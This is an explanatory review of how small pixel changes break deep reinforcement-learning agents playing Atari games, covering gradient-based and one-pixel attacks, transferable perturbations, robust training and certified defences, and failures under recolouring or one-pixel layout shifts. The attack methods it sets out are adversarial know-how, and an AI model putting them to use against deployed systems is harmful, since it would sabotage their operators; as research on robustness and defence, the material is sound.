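# Small pixel changes that break deep reinforcement-learning agents, and whether modular architectures limit the damage

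## How does an agent learn to act from pixels, and what counts as a small change?

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. The learning program, called the agent, receives an observation, picks an action, collects any reward that follows and adjusts its network to make better-rewarded actions more likely. Games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console, have long been the standard test. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network design on seven of these games from the screen image alone. It beat earlier methods on six of the games and an expert human player on three. Later agents far exceeded human scores on many more.

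Those scores come from an agent playing the same game it trained on. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this way of testing and report that policies often do badly when the environment changes even slightly. The change can be a few altered pixels, a new colour, or an object moved one pixel to the left. Some researchers therefore propose building agents from separate modules, so that a change would require retraining only one of them.

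### From screen to joystick

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The emulator, software that imitates the console, draws each frame 210 pixels high and 160 wide in a palette of 128 colours. Mnih and colleagues convert the frame to greyscale, shrink it to 110 × 84 pixels to save computation, and crop it to an 84 × 84 square around the playing area. The agent chooses an action on only every third or fourth frame and repeats it in between. A single frame does not show which way the ball is moving, so the network's input is a stack of the last four processed frames (84 × 84 × 4 numbers), which makes movement visible to the network (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

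This preparation affects how much a change on the screen alters the network's input. A new colour reaches the network only as a change in brightness, so two colours of equal brightness become the same grey. An object that moves by one screen pixel moves by about half a pixel in the 84 × 84 image, where the shift appears as slightly different greys along its edges.

Next comes the encoder, the part of the network that turns the image into a list of numbers, or features. It consists mostly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter's pattern matches at each position. *Paused Agent Replay Refresh* (2022) lists the layers of the version that became standard in 2015:

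- 32 filters of 8 × 8 pixels, moving four pixels at a time, which leaves a grid of 20 × 20 positions
- 64 filters of 4 × 4, moving two at a time, which leaves 9 × 9
- 64 filters of 3 × 3, moving one at a time, which leaves 7 × 7
- a fully connected layer, with a separate weight from every input to every output, which turns the resulting 3,136 numbers into 512 features

The network's convolutional filters apply the same weights at every position, but its fully connected layer has different weights for each of the 49 grid positions. That layer holds about 1.6 million of the network's roughly 1.7 million weights. An object in an unfamiliar place may therefore pass through weights that training never adjusted for it. Textbooks such as *Learning to Play* describe convolutional networks as shift-invariant, meaning that they recognise a pattern wherever it appears, but this description fits the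 filters rather than the whole network.

The policy head, here a single final layer, turns the 512 features into one number for each joystick action, of which there are at most 18. The agent acts, the emulator advances the game, and the change in score becomes the reward. During training, Mnih and colleagues count every gain as +1 and every loss as −1 so that they can use the same learning rate for every game, but this removes the difference between large and small rewards. Each update uses one training signal to adjust the weights of both the encoder and the policy head. Nothing in that signal forces the encoder to represent the ball and the paddle, or keeps knowledge of how to play out of the encoder.

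The update itself depends on the algorithm, and three algorithms recur in the experiments on small changes.

DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, learns action values Q(s, a), which estimate the total reward that will follow action a in state s. After each step, it draws a random batch of past experience from memory and moves its estimates towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action. It usually plays the action with the highest value, but makes a small share of random moves to keep exploring.

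Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts action probabilities directly, raising the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowering that of the others. Because unrestrained updates often wrecked the policy, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, added a clip. It removes any incentive to push the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, for example 0.8 to 1.2.

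*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) spreads training across many machines. Many "actors" play copies of the game and send their experience to a central learner, which trains a policy and a "critic" that estimates future reward. A correction called V-trace accounts for the actors' policies being slightly out of date. The name IMPALA is also often used for the larger of the paper's two networks, which has 15 convolutional layers and 1.6 million parameters. The smaller one has two convolutional layers and 1.2 million parameters.

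### The game and the picture of the game

The theory behind all three algorithms models the agent's world as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule T(s′|s, a) that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before; the standard theory also takes the rules to stay fixed over time (stationarity). The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return, where the return from time t is

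R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In Breakout, the state s includes the positions of the paddle and the remaining bricks, and the position and velocity of the ball. An agent that plays from pixels receives an observation o instead of the state. The observation mechanism, written p(o|s), produces o from s. In an Atari game this mechanism is the code that draws the screen, and on a robot it is the camera, the lens and the light in the room. Several states can produce the same screen, so the full model is a partially observable MDP.

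The notation matters because it separates the state of the world from the image the agent receives. Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car. Weather and time of day change what the camera records, a new city changes the situations the car encounters, and a different road surface changes what happens when it brakes. Any of these might make the car drive badly, but each would need a different kind of repair.

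### Four kinds of change

In a computed pixel perturbation, an attacker adds a pattern δ to the finished image, so the network receives o + δ. The attacker calculates δ to make the network act wrongly, and doesn't change the game or its drawing code. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) shows a frame of Breakout in which changing one pixel, about 0.01 per cent of the image, switches the chosen action from right to left.

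A change of appearance alters the observation mechanism but not the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests trained agents on altered Atari games, including versions that recolour objects but keep the rules, positions and speeds the same. Whoever picks the new colour ignores the network's weights, so a failure here is quite different evidence from a failure under attack.

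A layout change moves objects. In the same collection of games, a variant of Space Invaders shifts the shields that protect the player's cannon by one or three pixels, often too little for a person to notice. This also changes the rules, since a shot now stops at a slightly different place. Because the kinds of change overlap slightly, it is usually more useful to classify a change by what it mostly alters.

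Changes in how the world behaves alter the transition rule or the reward. In a Pong variant named LazyEnemy, the opponent's paddle stays still after returning the ball. Any single frame could come from the ordinary game, but what follows it is different. Researchers have fewer ready-made tests for these changes. Of the 55 benchmark environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, ten vary only the observation and one varies only the transition rule. They explain that redrawing or rearranging a simulated world is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

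### Small by which measure?

Work on computed perturbations usually measures their size by how the pixels change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the three common distances between an original image and an altered one. L0 counts the pixels that differ, L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any one pixel. These measures can disagree. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, turning one pixel of an 84 × 84 image from black to white gives an L0 of only 1 but an L∞ of 1, the maximum. Brightening every pixel by 1/255 gives the maximum L0, 7,056, but an L∞ of only about 0.004.

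*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) concludes that closeness in pixel distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight rotation or shift of an image is almost invisible to people but can be a large change in pixel distance. A small pixel distance can also go with a large change in what people perceive.

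In the third sense, which concerns the task, a change is small if the right action stays the same or the best attainable score hardly changes. Recolouring every object on the screen is obvious to the eye and can alter many pixels, but it doesn't change the right action. Moving the ball in Pong a short way near the end of the paddle alters only a few pixels, but it can be a large change in this sense because it can decide who wins the point.

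This last sense matters most for judging an agent. If the agent's play collapses when the right action has not changed, the fault lies in what it learned, whereas some loss is expected when the right action has changed. Some attacks make these cases hard to separate. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image-generating model to go beyond the usual pixel-distance limits and produce realistic frames with a different meaning. An agent that responds "wrongly" to such a frame may be responding sensibly to what the frame shows, so it is not clear that this counts as brittleness.

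### Scoring the damage

Most of the tests in question are zero-shot: the agent plays the changed game with no further training in it. The basic result is the return, which for evaluation usually means the plain game score without discounting. Raw scores do not compare across games, since a good score in Pong is 21 and in other games runs to many thousands. Researchers therefore use the human-normalised score,

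(agent − random) / (human − random),

which is 0 for an agent that presses buttons at random and 1, or 100 per cent, for the human reference player. That player is an average human in some studies and an expert in others, so "human level" is not a fixed mark.

For the effect of a modification, the more direct measure is performance change:

((modified − random on modified) − (original − random on original)) / |original − random on original|

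Here "modified" and "original" are the agent's scores in the two versions of the game. Suppose an agent scores 1,100 in the original, where random play scores 100, and 350 in the modified version, where random play scores 150. Its margin over random play falls from 1,000 to 200, so the performance change is −0.8, an 80 per cent loss. A value of 0 means no loss, −1 means the agent does no better than random play in the modified version, and anything below −1 means it does worse than random play.

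Subtracting a separate random-play score for each version roughly corrects for modifications that make the game easier or harder for everybody. But a change might lower the best score a skilled player can reach without affecting random play, and the formula would then count that drop as the agent's failure. The measure also makes weak agents look more robust than they are, because the score of an agent that never learned to play has little room to fall.

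Averages over many games also need care. Espeholt and colleagues trained a single agent on 57 Atari games. Its median human-normalised score was 59.7 per cent and its mean was 176.9 per cent, so the median puts it well below human level and the mean well above. A few games with very high scores can pull the mean up. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommend instead the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of all runs and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* uses it for altered games, first averaging the variants within each game so that a game with many variants does not dominate the result.

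## How little must an attacker change to make a trained agent fail?

An attacker who can calculate what to change needs to change very little. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) often halved an agent's score by altering each pixel by at most a thousandth of the range from black to white. Qu and colleagues later ruined an agent's game by changing a single pixel in about one frame in a hundred.

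### Following the gradient to the image

During training, a program works out how each weight affects a loss and adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can run the same calculation on the image. The weights now stay fixed, and the program works out how the loss would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. The loss J grows as the network puts less weight on the action it originally preferred, so raising J pushes the network towards a different action. Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which came from research on image classifiers:

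η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here η is the perturbation, x the image, θ the weights and y the network's output. The attack shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The attacker does not need to know the right action, only to assume that a well-trained agent already prefers it.

The steps are tiny, but they all push the network's output in the same direction. The network's input holds 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers. Suppose the network added these up, with weights of +1 and −1. Steps of 0.001 that matched the signs of the weights would move the total by about 28, whereas steps with random signs would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 0.17. Real networks are close enough to linear for such small changes that the method still works.

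The cap ε limits the L∞ distance. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the L2 distance and the L1 distance, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. An L1 limit lets an attacker concentrate the whole change in a few pixels. In one frame of Pong, the best attack under this limit drew a fake ball below the real one.

Huang et al. (2017) attacked agents trained with DQN, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO, the forerunner of PPO) and the actor-critic method A3C to play Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Every combination of game and algorithm was vulnerable. DQN agents were generally the most vulnerable, and L1 attacks did the most damage for the same perturbation limit ε. Kos and Song published a similar demonstration at about the same time.

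A change of 0.001 is smaller than one brightness level in an ordinary digital image, which has 256 levels about 0.004 apart. It would vanish if someone saved the altered frame as a normal image file. The attacker has to alter the numbers inside the agent's software, after the screen image has been converted, because no change on the screen itself could be that small.

All of this assumes a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's weights. A "black-box" attacker doesn't know them, but can train a similar agent, compute the perturbation on that agent and apply it to the target. Huang and colleagues found that this was less effective, and even less so when the two agents had learned with different algorithms, but it still cut scores significantly in most games. The few-pixel L1 attacks were almost as effective as in the white-box case.

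### One pixel, six frames

Qu and colleagues' attacker had no gradients or substitute agent and could only submit an image and read the action probabilities. They attacked agents trained with four algorithms (DQN, a version of PPO, and the actor-critic methods A2C and ACKTR) on Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Qbert and Beam Rider. The agents all came from a public collection, used the same network design and had trained for 40 million steps.

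For each frame, a search program looked for a pixel position and a brightness that would maximise

max_{j≠o} π(a_j | s + δ) − π(a_o | s + δ),

where a_o is the action the agent would have taken without interference. Once this difference is positive, another action has overtaken a_o and the attack on that frame has succeeded. The search was a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates and varies them, and it could query the agent up to 400 times per frame.

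Qu and colleagues also attacked only when the agent's action probabilities were concentrated on one action rather than nearly even. In Pong this tends to happen when the ball is close to the paddle, so a wrong move is likely to lose a point.

In Breakout, changing one pixel per attacked frame (0.01 per cent of the image) cut the scores of all four agents by more than half. In Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's score from 10,000 to zero, and in most of the games, changing four pixels defeated the agents almost completely. Attacking an average of only six frames out of about 535, still with one pixel each, cut the Breakout DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. The PPO agent's score dropped sharply after attacks on 27 frames.

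The rules of Breakout partly explain the six-frame result. The player has five lives and loses one whenever the paddle misses the ball, so a handful of well-timed mistakes can end the game. The change is also small only in the L0 sense, which counts the pixels altered. The pixel's brightness could change to any value, and one pixel in the shrunken image covers nearly five on the original screen.

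The study is less useful for ranking the algorithms because the researchers had to convert DQN's action values into probabilities, which led to far fewer attacks on DQN agents at the same threshold. That may be why DQN looked steadier in Pong and Seaquest.

### The same weak spots in other agents and games

If networks share weaknesses, an attacker doesn't have to start afresh on each one. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, tested this on six Atari games. She computed a perturbation from one randomly chosen frame and added it to every frame of a different episode. She measured the damage as a share of the gap between the agent's normal score and the score it would get by always choosing the worst action.

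Patterns made with a method that favours sparse perturbations lowered agents' performance by 52 to 100 per cent of that gap when they came from the same game, and by 31 to 99 per cent when they came from a different game. Random noise of the same L2 size lowered it by 3 to 8 per cent, though Korkmaz deliberately chose a size at which random noise would do little.

How well a pattern transfers between games depends on how the attacker computes it. With a second standard method, patterns from other games reduce performance by more than 90 per cent in Road Runner and Pong but by less than 4 per cent in Bank Heist, Crazy Climber and Time Pilot. So agents share sensitive directions only for some perturbations and some pairs of games. Korkmaz attributes the sharing to fragile visual cues that the games have in common.

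A fixed pattern can do more harm than one recomputed for every frame. In James Bond, the sparse method lowered the agent's performance by 10 per cent when the pattern was recomputed for each frame and by 61 per cent when it was fixed. The recomputed patterns pushed the agent towards a different action in each frame, while the fixed pattern kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles.

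### Simple changes compared with computed ones

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared computed perturbations with image changes designed without reference to the network. The latter altered the brightness and contrast, blurred the image, rotated or shifted it slightly, changed its perspective, or added compression artefacts. The comparison used the games Bank Heist, James Bond, Pong, Riverraid and Time Pilot.

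The simple changes did about as much damage as the computed ones, and sometimes more. In Bank Heist, rotating the image by 1.4 degrees cut the agent's score by 99.7 per cent and shifting it by one pixel in each direction cut it by 98.5 per cent, compared with 98.2 per cent for the computed perturbation. In James Bond, a shift of one pixel in one direction cut the score by 87 per cent and the computed perturbation cut it by 45 per cent. Korkmaz also estimated how different the images would look to a person, using a measure based on the internal activity of image-recognition networks. On that measure, the simple changes stayed closer to the original than the computed ones did, except for blurring in two games and compression in one.

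Harmful changes are therefore much easier to find than the work on gradients might suggest. But Korkmaz varied the strength of the changes by game, rotating the Pong image by 3 degrees, for example, and the Bank Heist image by 1.4. The results show that each game has mild changes that make the agent fail, but not how likely a mild change picked in advance is to do so.

### Training agents to resist

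The main defense against these attacks is to train the agent on the worst image an attacker could produce within some limit. Most of this work uses a 2020 model called the state-adversarial MDP (SA-MDP). When the true state is s, the attacker may show the agent any image from a set B(s), usually all images within a distance ε of the real one, but the game itself is unchanged and continues from s. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a broader version of adversarial training, in which the attacker may also change the transition rule.

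The first method to come out of this model, SA-DQN, adds a penalty to the ordinary DQN loss:

R(θ) = max{ max_{ŝ∈B(s)} max_{a≠a*} [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

Here a* is the action with the highest value in the unaltered image. The inner part finds the altered image ŝ in which another action's value is highest relative to that of a*. Training then lowers that action's value relative to that of a* until a* has the higher value by at least the margin c, even in this worst image.

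Finding the exact worst image takes too much computation for a large network, so researchers approximate it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for it with repeated gradient steps, but can miss it and so underestimate the danger. Another method calculates bounds on what the network could output for any image in the set, which overestimates the danger. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, found that training with bounds generally gave stronger resistance.

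Their own method, CAR-DQN, puts the worst case inside the learning error instead of adding a separate penalty. It minimises

max_{ŝ∈B(s)} | r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |

and gives extra weight to the experiences where this error is largest. The agent thus learns to assign the correct value to an action whether or not someone has altered the image. The table gives average scores over 50 games, without an attack and under a PGD attack that may change each pixel by 1/255. SA-DQN and CAR-DQN are the versions trained with bounds.

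| Game | DQN | DQN, attacked | SA-DQN | SA-DQN, attacked | CAR-DQN | CAR-DQN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 0.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 33.2 | 33.2 |
| Bank Heist | 1,317 | 22 | 1,236 | 1,232 | 1,350 | 1,348 |
| Road Runner | 41,492 | 0 | 46,372 | 44,960 | 49,398 | 49,456 |

Ordinary DQN loses all or nearly all of its score under attack, while the robust agents lose very little. Larger perturbations can still lower the robust agents' scores. At 5/255, five times the limit used in training, CAR-DQN keeps its full score in Pong and 1,191 points in Bank Heist, but falls to 15,592 in Road Runner. RADIAL-DQN, an earlier method that also trains with bounds, does better in Road Runner, scoring 23,248.

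Robust training now reduces ordinary performance less than it once did. SA-DQN scores about 12 per cent below normal in Freeway and 6 per cent below in Bank Heist. CAR-DQN scores 2 per cent below normal in Freeway and beats ordinary DQN in Bank Heist and Road Runner. Some of that gain may come from extra practice, since the robust agents started from a standard agent already trained for 6 million steps and then trained for another 4.5 million.

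In the SA-MDP, a policy that is best against the strongest attacker in every state may not exist, which led many researchers to expect a trade-off between ordinary performance and robustness. Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off is not fundamental. They consider an attacker who can only show images in which the best action is the same as in the real one, and prove that the best ordinary policy is then also the best robust policy. They justify this restriction by arguing that small pixel changes alter the best action in only a negligible share of states in complex games, which seems plausible for noise of 1/255. The proof concerns the ideal policy, and does not ensure that a network of limited size, trained for a limited time, will reach it.

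### Guarantees instead of test scores

A good score under attack shows only that the agent withstood the attacks that were tried. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) describes how early robust agents failed against stronger attacks and how researchers then began training agents against an adversary that also learns. Certified defences instead try to prove a limit on the damage an attack can do.

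One kind of certificate covers single frames. Li and colleagues calculated bounds guaranteeing that no perturbation of up to 1/255 would change CAR-DQN's action in 97 to 99 per cent of frames in three of the games and 76 per cent in Road Runner.

Another kind covers the score for a whole game. In "policy smoothing", the defender adds random noise to every frame the agent receives, runs many games and records how often the score reaches some level C. Call that probability P, and let σ be the strength of the noise. If an attacker then adds perturbations with a total L2 size of τ over the whole game, the probability of reaching C is still at least

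Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the agent reaches C in 90 per cent of noisy games, an attack with τ = σ can push that no lower than 61 per cent, and one with τ = 2σ no lower than 24 per cent. More noise gives a guarantee against larger attacks but makes the game harder to play.

In *CAMP in the Odyssey*, Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025) train agents specifically to improve this trade-off. Their method as much as doubled the guaranteed return in Cartpole, a simple balancing task with four input numbers, but the gains were smaller in Pong, Freeway and Bank Heist. In Pong and Freeway, agents trained without noise performed equally well with and without the method, though training with it took about twice as long.

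These guarantees cover only very small attacks. The strongest noise Wang and colleagues used in the Atari games had σ = 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Turning one pixel from black to white in one frame has an L2 size of 1, or ten times σ, and the formula guarantees practically nothing at that size. Changing every pixel of a single 84 × 84 frame by 1/255 has a size of about 0.33, which reduces a probability of 90 per cent to a guarantee of about 2 per cent. Smoothing therefore offers no useful guarantee against the one-pixel attack in Breakout, or against the perturbations in the table once they last longer than about one frame.

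Recent work has done more to extend the theory than to cover larger attacks. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) derives guarantees that account for how much the return varies as well as its average. In its tests, none of which involved images, training agents to avoid risk raised the guaranteed return at first, but lowered it once the agents became too cautious.

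### Does resistance to noise carry over?

Agents that withstand bounded pixel noise do not reliably withstand other changes. Korkmaz tested her simple changes on two kinds of robust agent, SA-DQN and RADIAL, in Bank Heist and Pong. At the strengths that ruined ordinary agents' scores, nearly all the changes ruined the robust agents' scores too. A small shift of the image reduced every agent's score by at least 98.9 per cent. The only clear success for a robust agent was against blurring in Bank Heist, where SA-DQN lost 0.3 per cent of its score and the ordinary agent lost 98 per cent.

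Korkmaz goes further and concludes that robust training makes agents more fragile. Those results cannot settle this, because almost every agent had already lost all its performance. She provides better evidence by varying the strength of each change. For example, over a range of modest brightness increases, the robustly trained agent's performance collapsed while the ordinary agent's barely dropped. She suggests that training against fine-grained noise makes an agent more vulnerable to broad changes such as brightness.

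Robust training does not remove the shared weak spots either. Korkmaz found that patterns computed on ordinary agents still reduced the performance of SA-DQN agents by 40 per cent in Road Runner, 76 per cent in Bank Heist and 100 per cent in Pong. These results do not contradict the scores in the table, because she limited the patterns' L2 size rather than the largest change to a pixel. Her later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), found that robust agents also have unstable directions that differ from those of ordinary agents and fluctuate much more over time.

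Cleaning up the image before the agent acts may carry over better to other kinds of image change. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* tests DP-DQN, a defence that uses an image-generating model to remove perturbations from each frame. In Freeway, DP-DQN scored about 29 under pixel noise of 15/255, 27.2 when the image was rotated by one degree and 26.8 when it was shifted by one pixel. That is a much smaller loss than Korkmaz found, but it comes from a single game that was not in her comparison.

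The same study shows that agents that resist noise can still fail under its own attack, which changes what the frame depicts, for instance by removing a pedestrian from a driving scene. In Pong, CAR-DQN's score fell from perfect to −20.8 or below when the attacker altered every frame. In Freeway, the attack cut DP-DQN's score to between 11 and 22. Some of this loss may not be brittleness, since the altered frames depict a different situation.

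### What a searched-for pixel says about ordinary use

The one-pixel results show that many frames contain a harmful pixel and that a program can find it, but not how often an agent would meet one by chance. A speck of dirt or a faulty sensor affects an arbitrary spot in the image, and nobody adjusts its brightness or times it for the moment when the ball reaches the paddle.

An 84 × 84 image allows about 1.8 million different one-pixel changes, and Qu and colleagues' program needed at most 400 queries to find one that worked. Harmful changes are therefore probably not extremely rare in the frames it attacked. This is only weak evidence, because the program used the result of each query to choose the next, and the study did not measure how often changing a randomly chosen pixel would change the agent's action.

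A lasting fault is more worrying than a momentary one because a permanent mark in exactly the wrong place could do repeated harm. Qu and colleagues found that the pixel from one attacked frame sometimes worked in the next without further search, and Korkmaz's fixed patterns worked for whole episodes. For everyday reliability, however, the shifts and rotations are more relevant than either of these attacks, because a slightly misaligned camera could produce them without an attacker.

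## Do agents fail under small changes that nobody computed to fool them?

They often do. A PPO agent that scored 391 in ordinary Breakout scored 4 when the paddle and ball turned red, and a DQN agent lost about 70 per cent of its performance in Space Invaders when the shields moved by one pixel. These changes don't always do damage, though. The Breakout agent scored 413 when all the bricks turned red, and a PPO agent did slightly better than usual in Space Invaders with the shifted shields.

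An agent may score low in such a test because it trained too little or in too narrow a range of situations, or because the changed game is harder. The earliest studies ran into all of these problems.

### Early tests

Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, built several variants of Breakout, one of which only moved the paddle up by a few pixels. They trained agents with A3C on the standard game and tested them on the variants without further training. With the paddle moved, the agents averaged 0.6 points per game, or 11.1 if they also received labels marking the objects on the screen. The researchers' own system, which learns rules about how objects affect one another and uses them to plan, averaged 41.4.

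This is weak evidence about pixel-based agents. The A3C agents had trained for only 200,000 frames, compared with the 200 million that later studies use, and the averages cover the best two of five training attempts. Kansky and colleagues gave no score for these agents in standard Breakout, so it is unclear how well they played before the game was changed.

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) ran a better-controlled test in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used Amidar, a game in which the player moves around a grid, avoids five enemies and earns points the first time it walks along each line segment. They wrote their own version of the game to create positions that never arise in normal play. In one example, they filled in one of the 88 segments before the game began. The agent's reward fell to about a tenth of normal, even though the change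 left it slightly closer to finishing the level.

Witty and colleagues also moved the player's starting position, shifted or removed enemies, and added a segment. The agent did worst with filled segments and new starting positions, often standing still until an enemy caught it. To check that the altered games were playable, they trained a new agent on each kind of alteration. For four of the five alterations, the new agent earned 74 to 94 per cent of what the original agent earned in the ordinary game. With enemies removed, it earned only 14 per cent, so a low score in that version is poor evidence of brittleness.

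The agent's training had been unusually narrow. Every game started from the same position and had no randomness, so the agent could do well by repeating much the same moves. Agents that took 50 random actions at the start of each training game scored almost twice as much in the altered versions, but training for longer slightly reduced performance there.

Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained DQN agents for 50 million frames on the default mode of each of four games, then tested them in the games' other modes. The developers had built in these modes to entertain human players. For comparison, Farebrother and colleagues trained new agents from scratch in each of those modes for the same number of frames.

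| Game and mode | Trained on the default mode | Trained on this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders, shields slide from side to side | 259 | 754 |
| Space Invaders, aliens invisible until hit | 179 | 518 |
| Breakout, bricks invisible until hit | 43 | 68 |
| Freeway, vehicles change speed | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Hero, game starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 |

The second column gives the score DQN can reach when trained in the new mode, which accounts for differences in difficulty. Agents trained in the default mode scored well below that, though in Breakout they still reached almost two-thirds of it. Some of these changes are not small, since starting Hero at level 5 puts the agent in mazes it may never have reached in training.

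Two other studies changed only what the agent saw. In *A Robustness Analysis of Deep Q Networks*, Tow, Shirazi and colleagues trained a DQN agent that averaged 284 points in Breakout, then pointed a cheap webcam at the monitor and let the agent play from the camera's picture. It averaged 2.5 points and scored nothing in more than half of its games. Adding 0.1 to every pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, reduced its score to the level of random play. An agent trained on noisy images did better through the webcam, with 10.7 points, but averaged only 30 on the clean screen.

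In 2020, Serafim, Nogueira and colleagues tested DQN agents in a simple scene from the shooting game Doom, where the agent slides left or right and shoots a stationary monster (*Investigating Deep Q-Network Agent Sensibility to Texture Changes on FPS Games*). They made four versions of the scene with different textures, trained an agent on each, and tested every agent on the other three. The agents failed eleven of these twelve tests. When only the monster's picture changed, the score of the agent trained on the standard version fell from 76 to 31.

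The only transfer that worked was from the standard version to a version with flat colours, where the agent scored 73. The reverse transfer failed completely, as the agent trained with flat colours scored 77 with flat colours but −240 in the standard version. So an agent may cope with a change in one direction but not in the other.

### Editing a running game

In May 2025, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* reported a much broader test. The researchers could not rewrite the Atari games because the source code is not public, so they built a tool called HackAtari that changes the emulated console's working memory while a game runs. It can overwrite a value such as an object's colour or horizontal position, and the game continues from the new value. HackAtari offers more than 224 variants of 33 games, including the Pong variant with the lazy opponent.

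The researchers tested agents trained with six algorithms: DQN, three refinements of it (M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. They trained the PPO agents themselves and took the others from public collections. All trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames. A quarter of the time, the emulator repeated the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's choice, so the agents could not succeed by memorising a fixed sequence of moves, as Witty and colleagues' agent could.

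The agents then played 17 games and 32 variants of them, one to four per game, without further training. C51 agents were available for only 12 of the games. Each score is the interquartile mean of 30 episodes.

Every algorithm did worse on average in the changed games. On the human-normalised scale, where a professional games tester scores 1, IMPALA's average fell by about 0.5 but stayed above 1, while the other algorithms' averages fell by between 1.0 and 1.4.

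### New colours and shifted shields

The table gives scores for changes to the games' appearance and layout, with the ordinary game first and the changed game second.

| Change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Boxing: player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
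| Boxing: boxers swap places | 92 → 47 | 99 → 57 | 94 → 94 |
| Freeway: all cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 |
| River Raid: new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 |
| Star Gunner: mountains removed | 59,269 → 50,838 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 1 pixel | 4,173 → 1,314 | 1,406 → 1,533 | 11,514 → 10,415 |
| Space Invaders: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |

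In Boxing, a score near 100 means the agent wins while its opponent scores almost nothing. With the agent's own boxer coloured red, all three agents scored slightly below random play, which gets about 1. In recoloured River Raid, they scored far below random play, which gets about 1,476.

The performance-change formula makes the Space Invaders results easier to compare. Random play scores 137.81 in the ordinary game and 117.50 with the shields moved by one pixel. For DQN, this gives

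((1,314 − 117.50) − (4,173 − 137.81)) / (4,173 − 137.81) = (1,196.50 − 4,035.19) / 4,035.19 ≈ −0.70,

a loss of about 70 per cent. For the same shift, PPO gained 12 per cent and IMPALA lost 9 per cent. When the shields moved by three pixels, DQN lost 91 per cent, PPO 19 per cent and IMPALA 29 per cent.

These figures are imprecise. DQN's score has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2,305 to 7,020 in the ordinary game and 949 to 2,302 with the one-pixel shift. The intervals almost overlap, so the drop is probably real but its size is uncertain. PPO's small gain and IMPALA's small loss could easily be noise. PPO's score also had less room to fall, because it was lower than DQN's in the ordinary game.

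The Breakout and Boxing results are much clearer. PPO's interval in Breakout is 366 to 409 in the ordinary game and 3 to 6 with the red paddle and ball. But PPO plays from greyscale images, and part of the loss could be because a red ball may stand out less in them than it does to a person seeing it in colour.

### The same change can ruin one agent and spare another

Turning all the bricks red did not hurt DQN or PPO, but it cut i-DQN's score from 259 to 103 and C51's from 41 to 23. When the shields were moved by one pixel, i-DQN's score rose from 3,225 to 3,853, while M-DQN's fell from 6,183 to 2,863. At three pixels, their scores fell to 1,037 and 820. All three DQN-type agents tested with moved shields failed at three pixels, but only two of them failed at one.

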